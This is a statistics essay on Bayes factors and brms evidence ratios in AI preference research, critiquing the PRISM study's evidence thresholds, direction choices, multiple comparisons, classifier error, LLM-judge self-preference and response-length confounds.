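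The *Supplemental Materials for ‘Bayes factors for mixed-effects models’* contain simulations of this method with 20 answers from each participant. With 200 participants, the Bayes factors usually supported H1 when the true effect was about 0.25 or more in log-odds, and usually gave strong evidence for H0 when the effect was at or near zero. When performance is close to guessing, the intercept is near zero, so H1 predicts only tiny effects and no data can distinguish it well from H0.

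The method also takes the scale of the prior from the same data it tests, and it needs a natural baseline such as guessing. Toxicity and refusal rates have no such baseline, so a researcher could instead take the expected effect from earlier comparisons of similar models.

The supplement recommends reporting a robustness region, whatever the source of the prior. This region is the range of prior scales that lead to the same conclusion. For the toxicity coefficient, BF10 is above 3 for every normal prior with a standard deviation between about 0.24 and 2.4, and it never reaches 10. Readers learn more from this range than from a single Bayes factor because they can check whether the effects they consider plausible lie inside it.

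### The case for and against

The main argument for Bayes factors is that they can support a null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.4 may come from a precise study where there is no effect or from a study too small to detect one. BF10 is close to 1 for the small study, and well below 1 for the precise study if H1 predicts effects that the study could have detected.

Evidence for no effect builds up slowly. If the estimate is exactly zero and the prior is Normal(0, 1), BF01 is about 1 divided by the standard error. A BF01 of 10 therefore requires a standard error of 0.1, and a BF01 of 100 requires a standard error of 0.01, which takes about a hundred times as much data. Studies of ordinary size therefore rarely produce extreme evidence for a null unless the prior is very wide. Evidence for a real effect grows much faster because z²/2 appears in an exponent.

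Bayes factors also allow researchers to check results as they come in. Stefan and colleagues describe designs in which data collection continues until BF10 passes 6 or falls below 1/6. Repeated checks of p-values raise the rate of false positives unless the researcher corrects for them. But if a simple null is true, the probability that BF10 ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, however often the researcher checks. This is useful for tests of language models, where running another batch of prompts is easy.

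The most serious objection to Bayes factors is that they depend on the prior. With enough data, the prior has little influence on an estimate, but the penalty for a wide prior remains in a Bayes factor. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn has criticised Bayes factors for this reason. If a researcher knows only that an effect should be positive and so uses a vague prior, the Bayes factor can favour the null merely because the effect is smaller than expected under that prior. Schad and colleagues respond that this is a reason to use better-informed priors and to report results for several of them.

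Critics also object that an effect of exactly zero is seldom believable, because almost any change to a prompt slightly alters a language model's output probabilities. The point null still works well as a stand-in for effects "too small to matter" when the standard error is much larger than those effects. It stops working well in a very large study, where a company deciding whether a more expensive model is worth the money would be better served by a region of practical equivalence.

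## Evidence ratios for the direction of an effect

The Bayes factors that Kyrychenko and colleagues report in the PRISM preference study are evidence ratios. An evidence ratio is the probability that a coefficient has the stated sign divided by the probability that it has the opposite sign. It is easy to compute and hardly depends on the width of the prior, but it concerns only the direction of an effect and is not a test against the point null.

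### Two calculations in one column

The R package brms has a function called hypothesis(), which takes a statement about a coefficient and returns a row of figures. For the statement "β > 0", as the manual page brms' *Non-Linear Hypothesis Testing* explains, the column "Evid.Ratio" contains:

P(β > 0 | data) / P(β < 0 | data)

The function estimates this ratio by counting posterior draws. If 3,800 of 4,000 draws are above zero and 200 are below, the ratio is 19.

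The same column contains BF01 for the statement "β = 0", calculated as a Savage-Dickey density ratio. A large value supports the null. The function returns it only if the coefficient has a proper prior and the user has told brms to also draw from the priors.

A user asked in the forum thread *Why does hypothesis() give strong evidence-ratio for 'xxx = 0'* why the same effect had an evidence ratio of 15.92 for being above zero and 95.57 for being equal to zero. The estimate was 0.19, with a standard error of 0.12. The data seemed to be strong evidence both for a positive effect and for no effect.

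The ratio of 15.92 for "above zero" means that about 94 percent of the posterior draws were positive. The ratio of 95.57 for "equal to zero" mostly reflects the prior. A normal posterior with this mean and standard error has a density of about 0.95 at zero, so the prior density there must have been about 0.01, which corresponds to a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 40. Most effects under such a prior would be so large that 0.19 is practically zero by comparison. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the ratio for "equal to zero" would fall to about 2.4, while the ratio for "above zero" would stay at about 16.

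### When an evidence ratio is a Bayes factor

The Bayes factor for a positive against a negative effect is the posterior odds of the two signs divided by their prior odds. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the prior odds are 1 and the evidence ratio equals this Bayes factor. If the prior favors one sign, the two differ. For example, a Normal(1, 1) prior puts 84 percent of its probability above zero, so the prior odds are 5.3 and an evidence ratio of 10 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.9.

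In the forum thread *Evidence ratios when using default priors*, a user asked whether brms's default priors are acceptable for directional Bayes factors. Paul Bürkner, who wrote the package, replied that a directional statement "would not compute Bayes factors", so the default priors were fine. He suggested reporting the posterior probability of the direction because it is more intuitive than the ratio, and always including the estimate and its credible interval.

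The prior in the PRISM preference study is centred on zero, so the published ratios are Bayes factors for one sign against the other. But the paper describes a value above 100 as definitive evidence "for the alternative hypothesis", which most readers will take to mean evidence for an effect over no effect. An evidence ratio can't provide that, because the effect is nonzero under both of its hypotheses.

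### Why direction is easier to establish

The blog post *Redefine Statistical Significance Part VI*, by the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, illustrates the difference with a board game that Wagenmakers lost 5–2 to his son Theo. If Theo and his father are equally skilled, the probability that Theo wins exactly five of seven games is 16.4 percent. If Theo is better, and all chances of winning between 50 and 100 percent are equally plausible, the probability is 21.4 percent. If Theo is worse, it is 3.6 percent. The result is therefore 5.9 times as probable if Theo is better as it is if he is worse, but only 1.3 times as probable as it is if the two are equally skilled.

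Bayes factors and evidence ratios can differ widely for the same dataset. *A Tutorial on Conducting and Interpreting a Bayesian Independent T‐Test* tests whether an intervention raises examination scores. It reports a Bayes factor of 10.79 for an effect in either direction against no effect, and 21.55 for a positive effect against no effect. With a symmetric prior, the first figure is the average of the Bayes factors for a positive and a negative effect, so the Bayes factor for a negative effect against no effect is only about 0.03. Dividing 21.55 by this gives an evidence ratio of at least several hundred for a positive effect against a negative one. The exact value is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

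The evidence ratio can even stay the same while the evidence for an effect disappears. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, constructed three datasets that each leave 2 percent of the posterior below zero, for an evidence ratio of 48:

| Observations | Evidence ratio, positive against negative | BF10, effect against no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 | 2 |
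| 82 | 48 | 1 |
| 332 | 48 | 1/2 |

In the largest dataset, the estimate is so close to zero that the null predicts the data twice as well as the alternative. Someone could consistently believe that the effect is probably absent but almost certainly positive if it exists. Jeffreys treated the sign of an effect as a problem of estimation, not testing.

An evidence ratio also cannot support the null hypothesis. The blog post *Curiouser and Curiouser* points out that an estimate of exactly zero is the best possible evidence for no effect, yet it gives an evidence ratio of 1, however large the sample. A study too small to be informative also gives a ratio near 1. In analysis 2 of the PRISM preference study, the estimated difference between white users and others in their preference for affinity is 0.001, with a ratio of 1.02. Only the interval, from −0.254 to 0.253, shows that the difference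 could still be substantial.

### What the thresholds mean as probabilities

If the evidence ratio is R, the stated direction has a posterior probability of R/(R + 1). Under a flat prior, the remaining probability equals a one-sided p-value. If the estimate is b and its standard error is e, the posterior under this prior is normal with mean b and standard deviation e. The probability that the coefficient is below zero is then the area under the standard normal curve to the left of −b/e, which is also the one-sided p-value for a positive effect.

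| Evidence ratio | Probability of the stated direction | Standard errors from zero | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 19 | 95% | 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1.96 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2.33 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.09 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

*Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) derives the same result for a normal prior whose standard deviation approaches infinity, and a standard deviation of 10⁶ is close enough to that limit. The match also holds in practice with moderate priors. In *Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework*, Makowski, Ben-Shachar and colleagues (2019) simulated 36,000 datasets and fitted regressions with Normal(0, 1) priors. They measured the probability of direction, which is the share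 of the posterior on the more probable side of zero. They found that doubling the remaining share gave the two-sided p-value.

The PRISM preference study's threshold of 100 is therefore about as strict as requiring a two-sided p-value below 0.02, and its lower threshold of 10 is looser than the usual 0.05. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, adds that a one-sided p-value is a valid probability of getting the sign wrong only under a diffuse prior. People usually test hypotheses when they suspect that the effect may be zero or close to it, and a diffuse prior describes that suspicion poorly. *Three insights from a Bayesian interpretation of the one-sided P value* (2017) likewise recommends such tests of direction only when the null is already known to be false.

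Papers report this quantity under different names, so the same strength of evidence can get very different labels. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) tested whether readers find a misleading sentence harder to reinterpret when its ambiguous part is longer. It reports the probability of direction and calls a result significant above 97.5 percent. For human readers of sentences that end on the critical word, the probability was 97.38 percent, which the paper describes as approaching significance. That is an evidence ratio of 37, or "very strong" on the scale with boundaries at 3, 10, 30 and 100. For reading times predicted from language models, the effect went the other way with a probability of 99.25 percent, which the paper calls statistically significant. That is an evidence ratio of 132, which would have been labeled "definitive" in the PRISM preference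 study.

In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) applied Bayes-factor labels to evidence ratios from only nine design students. The students used an image generator with text prompts, with sketches, or with sketches and short tags. The posterior probability that they enjoyed sketching less than writing prompts was 99 percent, which the paper calls "extreme evidence". A rough normal approximation to the published posterior, with the study's Normal(0, 2) prior, gives a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of an effect over no effect, which would count as moderate evidence.

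The lower mark in the PRISM preference study, a dagger for a "BF" between 10 and 100, is even more misleading. If a ratio is below 19, the published 90 percent interval must include zero, and six of the 11 results with a dagger have ratios below 19. For example, in controversial conversations the ratio for affinity in analysis 1a is 11.1, with an interval from −0.059 to 0.792, and the ratio for compassion in analysis 1b is 13.5, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.245.

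### Counting the draws behind a ratio

Since the function counts draws, readers can work backwards from a published ratio. Dividing the total number of draws by the ratio plus 1 gives the number on the opposite side of zero:

| Published ratio | Draws on the stated side | Draws on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| 124 | 3,968 | 32 |
| 141.857 | 3,972 | 28 |
| 999 | 3,996 | 4 |
| 3,999 | 3,999 | 1 |
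| Inf | 4,000 | 0 |

The ratio of 141.857 appears three times in the tables, for three unrelated coefficients, because each happened to have 28 opposite draws.

These small counts make the ratios unreliable near the threshold. The ratio of 124, for toxicity in controversial conversations in analysis 1a, comes from 32 opposite draws. That count has a standard error of about 5.7, so two standard errors either way gives 21 to 43 opposite draws and ratios of about 92 to 189. If the draws are independent, another run on the same data would have about a one in six chance of giving a ratio below 100 and losing the asterisk. A normal curve with the published estimate of 0.914 and standard error of 0.392 gives a ratio of almost exactly 100.

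In analysis 2, the difference between white users and others in their dislike of toxicity has an evidence ratio of 96.6, from 11,877 draws in one direction and 123 in the other. It would have passed the threshold if five of the 12,000 draws had switched to the majority direction. Another run would have about a 40 percent chance of passing, so results this close to the threshold should not get different labels.

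The number of draws limits how large a ratio can be. "Inf" means that no draw fell on the opposite side, and brms's manual suggests reading it as "greater than S", where S is the number of draws. That reading is slightly too confident. If the true probability of the opposite sign were 0.075 percent, which is a ratio of about 1,330, 4,000 draws would still include none with that sign 5 percent of the time.

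The article prints "BF = 4,000" for such results in its text, as if it were a measured value. The preference for reasoning and nuance in analysis 1b is 29 standard errors from zero and has a reported ratio of 4,000. The weaker preference for reasoning among users who want AI to reflect their values is 4 standard errors from zero, but its reported ratio is up to 12,000 because the team took three times as many draws in analysis 2. Large ratios can be in the wrong order even within one regression. In analysis 1b, compassion is 4.6 standard errors from zero and has a ratio of 3,999 because one draw fell on the other side of zero, while curiosity is 3.8 standard errors from zero and has a ratio of "Inf".

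### Choosing the direction

A one-sided test requires the researcher to state a direction. Kyrychenko and colleagues tested three attributes in opposite directions in analyses 1a and 1b:

| Attribute, all conversations | Direction in 1a (highest score) | Ratio | Direction in 1b (score) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | above zero | Inf | below zero | Inf |
| Compassion | below zero | 9.3 | above zero | 3,999 |
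| Toxicity | above zero | 142 | below zero | Inf |

The outcomes differ, so opposite effects are possible. But the paper gives no reason to expect them, and it calls the positive association between toxicity and the highest score surprising.

The team seems to have taken the directions from the estimates. In analyses 2 and 3, all 77 stated directions match the sign of the estimate, even for the difference of 0.001 in the preference for affinity. Of the 28 ratios in analysis 2, 17 are between 1 and 10, and none is below 1. If the true differences were close to zero and the team had fixed the directions beforehand, about half of these 17 ratios should have been below 1. The chance that all 17 would be above 1 is about 1 in 131,000, if the estimates are independent. In analyses 1a and 1b, where each attribute has one direction for all types of conversation, 13 of the 14 directions match the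 estimate for all conversations.

Choosing the direction after seeing the estimate does not change the posterior. The probability that the toxicity coefficient in analysis 1a is positive is 99.3 percent whichever direction the researcher tests. But the choice does make a result more likely to pass the threshold by chance. If the true effect is zero, the ratio exceeds 100 in about 1 percent of studies when the direction is fixed in advance and in about 2 percent when it follows the estimate, because estimates on either side of zero can then pass. The asterisks also depend on the direction tested. If the team had tested "toxicity below zero" in both analyses, the ratio in 1a would have been 28/3,972, or 0.007, with no asterisk.

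Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues avoided this problem by stating every hypothesis in the direction they expected (sketching better than text) and reporting the logarithm of the ratio. Positive values support the expected direction and negative values support the opposite one, so unexpected results are as easy to see as expected ones.

### How many results would pass by chance

The PRISM preference study reports 57 tests in analyses 1a and 1b, 28 in analysis 2 and 49 in analysis 3. If every effect were zero and each direction followed the estimate, a ratio would exceed 10 with a probability of 2/11 and exceed 100 with a probability of 2/101. The table compares the expected numbers with the published ones:

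| Analysis | Tests | Above 10, expected | Above 10, found | Above 100, expected | Above 100, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | 57 | 10.4 | 34 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 2 | 28 | 5.1 | 11 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 49 | 8.9 | 47 | 1.0 | 45 |
| All | 134 | 24.4 | 92 | 2.7 | 81 |

If the directions were fixed in advance, the expected numbers would be half as large, with 12.2 evidence ratios above 10 and 1.3 above 100. These expected numbers hold even though many of the tests share data.

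If the regressions describe the data correctly, chance cannot explain most of the 81 results with evidence ratios above 100. But one or two may well be false, most likely among the six with ratios between 100 and 250. One of these six is the interaction in analysis 1b between toxicity in the user's message and toxicity in the response, with a coefficient of 0.244 and a standard error of 0.104. The paper's warning that personalised models could create feedback loops of negative content depends on this result.

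The results marked with daggers in analysis 2 are much weaker. If all 28 differences between groups of users were zero, about 4.5 ratios would fall between 10 and 100 by chance, and the study found six.

Researchers disagree about whether such numbers call for a correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive among 134 tests below 5 percent would require an evidence ratio of about 5,400, which is too high to measure with 4,000 draws. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that Bayesian statistics can distinguish relevant from irrelevant corrections but frequentist statistics cannot. A reply, *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, objects that the right correction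 depends on the purpose of the study and how harmful each kind of error is. It considers the Bonferroni correction suitable only when real effects are very unlikely and false positives are far more harmful than missed effects. A study of which attributes people like in chatbot answers is unlikely to meet both conditions.

### The argument that multilevel models need no correction

Many Bayesian researchers skip corrections for multiple comparisons because of an argument in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009). Classical corrections widen the intervals without changing the estimates. Multilevel models, another name for mixed-effects regressions, instead use partial pooling, which pulls the noisiest estimates most strongly toward the shared mean, so fewer of them look large by chance.

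Suppose a researcher tests many effects whose true sizes vary around zero with a standard deviation half the standard error of each estimate. With a flat prior, about 3.7 percent of the evidence ratios exceed 100. About 11 percent of those support the wrong sign, although a ratio of 100 implies an error rate of 1 percent. With a prior that matches the true spread, only about three ratios in a million exceed 100. Gelman's blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) makes the same point, that confident claims should be very rare when effects are small compared with the noise. The post assumes that the prior and the model of the data are correct.

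The argument therefore holds only if the compared effects share a distribution whose spread the regression estimates. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) states this condition explicitly, and Ogle (2019) likewise describes pooling as applying to group-level parameters that come from a parent distribution. Including random effects for other parts of the data does not satisfy this condition.

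*Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims about research, seems to overlook this requirement. It gives two reasons for not correcting for multiple comparisons. The first is that its regressions include random effects for participants and conclusions. Those effects pool the deviations of individual participants and conclusions, but they do not shrink differences between conditions that enter the regression as fixed effects. The second reason, that the team preregistered its analyses, is better because preregistration limits the number of comparisons the researchers could have tried.

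The same objection applies to the PRISM preference study. Its regressions pool users, conversations and language models, but all the published tests concern fixed effects, whose prior has a standard deviation of 10⁶ and is too wide to shrink them. The separate regressions for each type of conversation also share no information.

A rough calculation shows what pooling could do in analysis 2. If the 28 differences between groups of users come from a normal distribution around zero, the published estimates and standard errors fit best with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Using this distribution as the prior gives new evidence ratios for the 11 results that passed 10:

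| Difference in preference | Published ratio | Ratio after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance, users who want AI to reflect their values | Inf | 5,600 |
| Reasoning and nuance, white users | 11,999 | 2,600 |
| Personal story, users under 45 | 11,999 | 320 |
| Toxicity, users under 45 | 799 | 14 |
| Curiosity, users who want AI to reflect their values | 428 | 160 |
| Toxicity, white users | 97 | 6 |
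| Curiosity, users under 45 | 37 | 22 |
| Reasoning and nuance, men | 30 | 18 |
| Affinity, users who want AI to reflect their values | 22 | 8 |
| Compassion, users under 45 | 15 | 9 |
| Personal story, white users | 14 | 8 |

Four results exceed 100 instead of five, and seven exceed 10 instead of 11. The ratios for toxicity fall most because their standard errors are about three times as large as those for reasoning. The calculation may lower the toxicity ratios too much, since it assumes that differences in all seven preferences have the same typical size. Responses probably vary less in toxicity than in reasoning, so a realistic difference per unit of toxicity could be larger. A regression that estimated a separate spread for each attribute would shrink the toxicity results less, but four differences per attribute would provide little information about each spread.

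Pooling also does not help with choices that researchers make after seeing the data, such as the direction of a test or how they group users. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman as later saying, "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons".

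## Why a Bayes factor above 100 is not definitive

In the PRISM preference study, an evidence ratio above 100 counts as definitive, but two results on toxicity pass that threshold with opposite signs. In analysis 1a, more toxic responses were more likely to get the highest score in their conversation, with a coefficient of 0.729 and an evidence ratio of 142. In analysis 1b, more toxic responses got lower scores, with a coefficient of −0.659 and no posterior draw above zero. The results for curiosity also pass the threshold with opposite signs, with coefficients of 0.324 in analysis 1a and −0.159 in analysis 1b.

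### Explaining the opposite signs

Both outcomes come from the same movements of the same slider, so people cannot have changed their minds in between. The reversal must come from how each analysis uses the scores. The results for each type of conversation give a first clue (standard errors in brackets):

| Conversations | Toxicity, highest score | Toxicity, score | Curiosity, highest score | Curiosity, score |
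|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.729 (0.285) | −0.659 (0.123) | 0.324 (0.089) | −0.159 (0.042) |
| Unguided | 0.225 (0.592) | −0.123 (0.251) | 0.508 (0.137) | −0.103 (0.067) |
| Value-guided | 0.726 (0.675) | −0.243 (0.263) | −0.011 (0.172) | −0.324 (0.072) |
| Controversial | 0.914 (0.392) | −0.655 (0.189) | 0.129 (0.172) | −0.287 (0.086) |

The reversal for curiosity comes largely from pooling different types of conversation. Curious responses won more often in unguided conversations but scored clearly lower only in the other two types. The reversal for toxicity is harder to explain because both effects appear in controversial conversations.

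One possibility is that users disagree about toxic answers. Suppose three ordinary answers always get 60, 65 and 70, while a toxic answer gets 85 from 35 percent of users and 20 from the rest. The toxic answer wins 35 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 22 percent for the ordinary answers, but its average score is 43. Both coefficients would then be correct. If so, the scores of toxic answers should be unusually spread out, which anyone could check in the published data.

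The study offers some evidence that raters were divided, since users whose own messages were more toxic marked down toxic responses less. But if the coefficient for this interaction, 0.244, can be added to −0.659, the result is −0.415, so even users with the most toxic messages would tend to give toxic responses lower scores.

The logarithm in analysis 1b gives very low scores extra weight, which may add to the reversal. In the example, averaging the logarithms lowers the toxic answer's typical score from 43 to 33. Taking logarithms doesn't affect analysis 1a, because it cannot change which response has the highest score.

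The two analyses also differ in which responses they compare. Suppose every answer about a bitter political dispute gets a toxicity score of 0.3 and about 40 points from the user, and every answer about a recipe gets 0.02 and about 80 points. Toxicity can't explain the differences in points within either conversation because it is constant there, but the conversation with higher toxicity has lower scores. Analysis 1b can pick up this pattern because a random intercept for the conversation removes only part of the difference between conversations. Analysis 1a largely can't, since each conversation has one winner regardless of its topic. Subtracting the conversation's average toxicity from that of each response would separate comparisons within conversations from comparisons between them.

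Analysis 1a treats competing responses as independent trials and also mixes conversations with two, three and four responses. By chance, a response wins 50 percent of the time against one rival and 25 percent of the time against three. If models failed to answer more often on heated topics, the remaining responses would be more toxic and more likely to win. A conditional logit would remove this effect.

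Refusals could also produce the positive coefficient. On a controversial topic, one model may decline to answer while another discusses it in words that the classifier associates with toxicity. If users prefer a real answer, the response with the higher toxicity score will win. Together, this explanation and the one about heated topics could account for both signs even if users don't care about toxicity itself. Neither explanation has been tested on these data.

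Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that training on pairwise preferences may lose important details because it simplifies human feedback. This is plausible if raters are divided, since a record of which answer won would not show how strongly the other users disliked the toxic answer. But this explanation works only if both coefficients describe real preferences, and the other explanations give reason to doubt that they do.

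The evidence ratio of 142 reflects none of this, because it is calculated as if the regression were correct. Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident that it is, and thinks either sign is equally likely if it is not. The probability of a positive association is then 0.8 × 0.993 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89 percent, which gives odds of about 8 to 1. Even an infinite evidence ratio would raise the odds only to 9 to 1. With an infinite ratio, the reader would still need to be at least 98 percent confident in the regression to reach odds of 100 to 1.

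### Errors in the attribute scores

The regressions treat each classifier probability as an exact measurement of the attribute. If the score is in fact the true value x plus random error, a linear regression with one predictor estimates:

β × λ, with λ = var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 0.5 and a true coefficient of 1 shrinks to 0.5. Collecting more responses only narrows the credible interval around 0.5. The formula is approximate in a logistic regression.

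Random error in a single predictor makes an effect look smaller but does not reverse its sign. With several predictors, error can also create an effect. Suppose people care about attribute 1 and not about attribute 2, and the two are unrelated. The classifier, however, overrates both in the same responses, perhaps because it reacts to a certain polite phrase. If each attribute has a variance of 1 and the shared error has a variance of v, the regression estimates:

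- attribute 1: β(1 + v)/(1 + 2v)
- attribute 2: −βv/(1 + 2v)

With β = 1 and v = 0.5, the coefficients are 0.75 and −0.25. The second is negative because a high score for attribute 2 suggests that the classifier has also overrated attribute 1, and the regression corrects for this. With 10,000 independent responses and a residual standard deviation of 1, the false coefficient would be about 26 standard errors below zero, and its evidence ratio would be "Inf".

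Measurement error in only one of two correlated attributes has a similar effect. Suppose two attributes each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9, and people care only about the first. If λ is 0.7 for the first and the classifier measures the second perfectly, the regression gives the first a coefficient of 0.31β and the second 0.62β, so the second seems twice as important as the first.

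Reasoning and nuance, which correlated at about 0.9, carry this risk. Before combining them, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested the part of each that the other did not explain, and found roughly equal coefficients for the highest score. Multiplying the two attributes avoids having to separate their effects, but the result then doesn't describe either one alone. The product also magnifies shared errors at the top of the scale. If the classifier overrates both by 0.1, the product rises from 0.64 to 0.81 when the true values are 0.8, but only from 0.04 to 0.09 when they are 0.2.

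The size of such errors depends on the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and found many signs of problems. On tweets from members of the US Congress, its toxicity scores detected political incivility with an F1 of at most 0.33 at any cut-off. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are uncivil with the share of uncivil messages that get flagged, and its maximum is 1. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. The same kind of error could make an answer about a controversial subject look toxic.

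The classifier also changed over time without version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Such a change matters less within a study that scores all responses at once, but it can prevent a replication from getting the same result. The service also read only the first 501 characters, a flaw that probably had little effect on the PRISM study because a 50-word answer has only about 300.

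Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026, ahead of the service's closure at the end of the year. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare new classifiers with the old one.

There is less published evidence on the bridging attributes. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), a project with Jigsaw staff, presents a benchmark for reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion built from 11,973 comments on news sites. Its definitions closely resemble those of the API, although the paper does not say that the API was trained on these labels. In two pilot studies, the team measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the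 second, after the team had improved the definitions. The team then trained a small group of annotators, who met weekly to discuss difficult cases.

A classifier that works on news comments may still fail on chatbot answers. A commenter who asks a follow-up question probably wants to know the answer, but a chatbot may end every reply with one by default. A language model has no true personal stories to tell, so the negative coefficient for personal stories may reflect a dislike of made-up experiences. Researchers could check how accurate the scores are on these responses by having people label a few hundred of them. They could then include the estimated error in the regression by treating each response's true attribute as another unknown, which brms allows.

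### Bias in the judge

Judge errors are especially harmful when they differ between the models under comparison. Pombal and colleagues measured whether language-model judges favour their own answers. They had 12 models answer the same tasks and judge the answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. For each judge, they calculated how often it marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers to get a self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias.

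In two of the benchmarks, a program can check the criteria. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and the LiveCodeBench tasks were 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more subjective criteria, for which a majority vote of five judges served as the reference. These are some of the ratios with their 95 percent confidence intervals:

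| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) | 1.54 (1.44 to 1.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) | 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) | 1.12 (1.07 to 1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.27) | 1.34 (1.30 to 1.38) | 0.71 (0.69 to 0.73) |

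The bias varies so much between judges and tasks that no standard correction would work. High accuracy does not prevent it either. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, but it also had by far the highest ratio. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups of answers of similar difficulty, which suggests that it is not high just because GPT-5's own failures are harder to spot. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the team resampled individual verdicts even though many tests belong to the same problem.

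A panel of judges reduces the bias without removing it. The ratio for GPT-5's answers on LiveCodeBench fell from 20.15 to 4.18 when five judges from different model families decided by majority vote. The judges also agreed more than expected by chance on tests that every model had failed. Since the correct verdict was always the same on these tests, the agreement must come from shared mistakes, which a vote cannot correct.

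On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than expected from how it scored other models. Suppose a judge adds 4 points to its own answers when comparing them with those of an equally good model. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, 500 independent answers per model would put this false difference 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives an evidence ratio of about 170. With 1,000 answers per model, the ratio would be in the thousands.

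A regression can estimate judge bias if the data include more than one judge. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian ordinal regression whose linear part is:

η = β₀ + (judge) + (model) + (judge × model)

The judge term measures how strict each judge is, and the last term measures whether a judge favours particular models. Suppose human raters give model A an average of 6.0 and model B 6.2, while a judge from A's family gives them 5.8 and 5.5. The judge is stricter than the humans overall, but it scores A 0.3 points above B, while the humans score A 0.2 points below B, so the judge favours A by 0.5 points relative to the humans. With only this judge's scores, a researcher could not tell this bias from a real advantage.

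Dubois and colleagues look for self-preference by comparing a judge's interaction coefficients for two models. This comparison can mislead because the regression has more coefficients than combinations of judge and model, so the priors partly determine how much of a real quality difference is attributed to the interaction. Subtracting one judge's gap between the models from another judge's gap, as in the example, avoids this problem. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but provide no evidence about real judges.

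The same regression can show why judges disagree. In one simulation, humans and language-model judges agreed less often than they would by chance. Agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each judge's overall strictness from the predicted scores, so the judges had differed mainly in how they used the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, find that a judge's instructions can also bias its scores, through the order of the scoring criteria, the labels for the scores and the score attached to a reference answer.

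Human judges vary too. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. Differences in the experts' strictness accounted for 26 percent of the variance, and differences between papers for 18 percent. In a larger regression, which let each expert value different qualities in a paper, the experts accounted for 61 percent. That figure is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that all the effects together explain 42 percent, but the experts also accounted for more of the variance than the papers did in the simpler regressions.

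### Response length and other omitted causes

A coefficient can also reflect a variable the regression omits. Kyrychenko and colleagues do not list response length among their predictors, although people often prefer longer answers. If length raises the log-odds of winning by γ per 100 characters, and responses with a one-unit higher attribute score are δ hundred characters longer, the attribute's estimated coefficient is roughly β + γδ.

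In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied the odds of winning by 1.57, which suggests that γ is roughly 0.45 in log-odds per 100 characters. Adding length to the regressions considerably reduced the differences between the models. The prompted version's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, so its shorter answers explained much of that disadvantage.

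If the same γ applied to the original PRISM responses, and responses with a one-unit higher product of reasoning and nuance were 100 characters longer, length would account for 0.45 of the coefficient of 1.036. The real share may be smaller, since the organisers told the models to stay within 50 words.

However, controlling for length may remove part of the effect of reasoning, because giving reasons takes words. Researchers should therefore report the coefficient both with length in the regression, which describes a preference for reasoning among answers of equal length, and without it, which describes a preference for reasoned answers as models actually write them.

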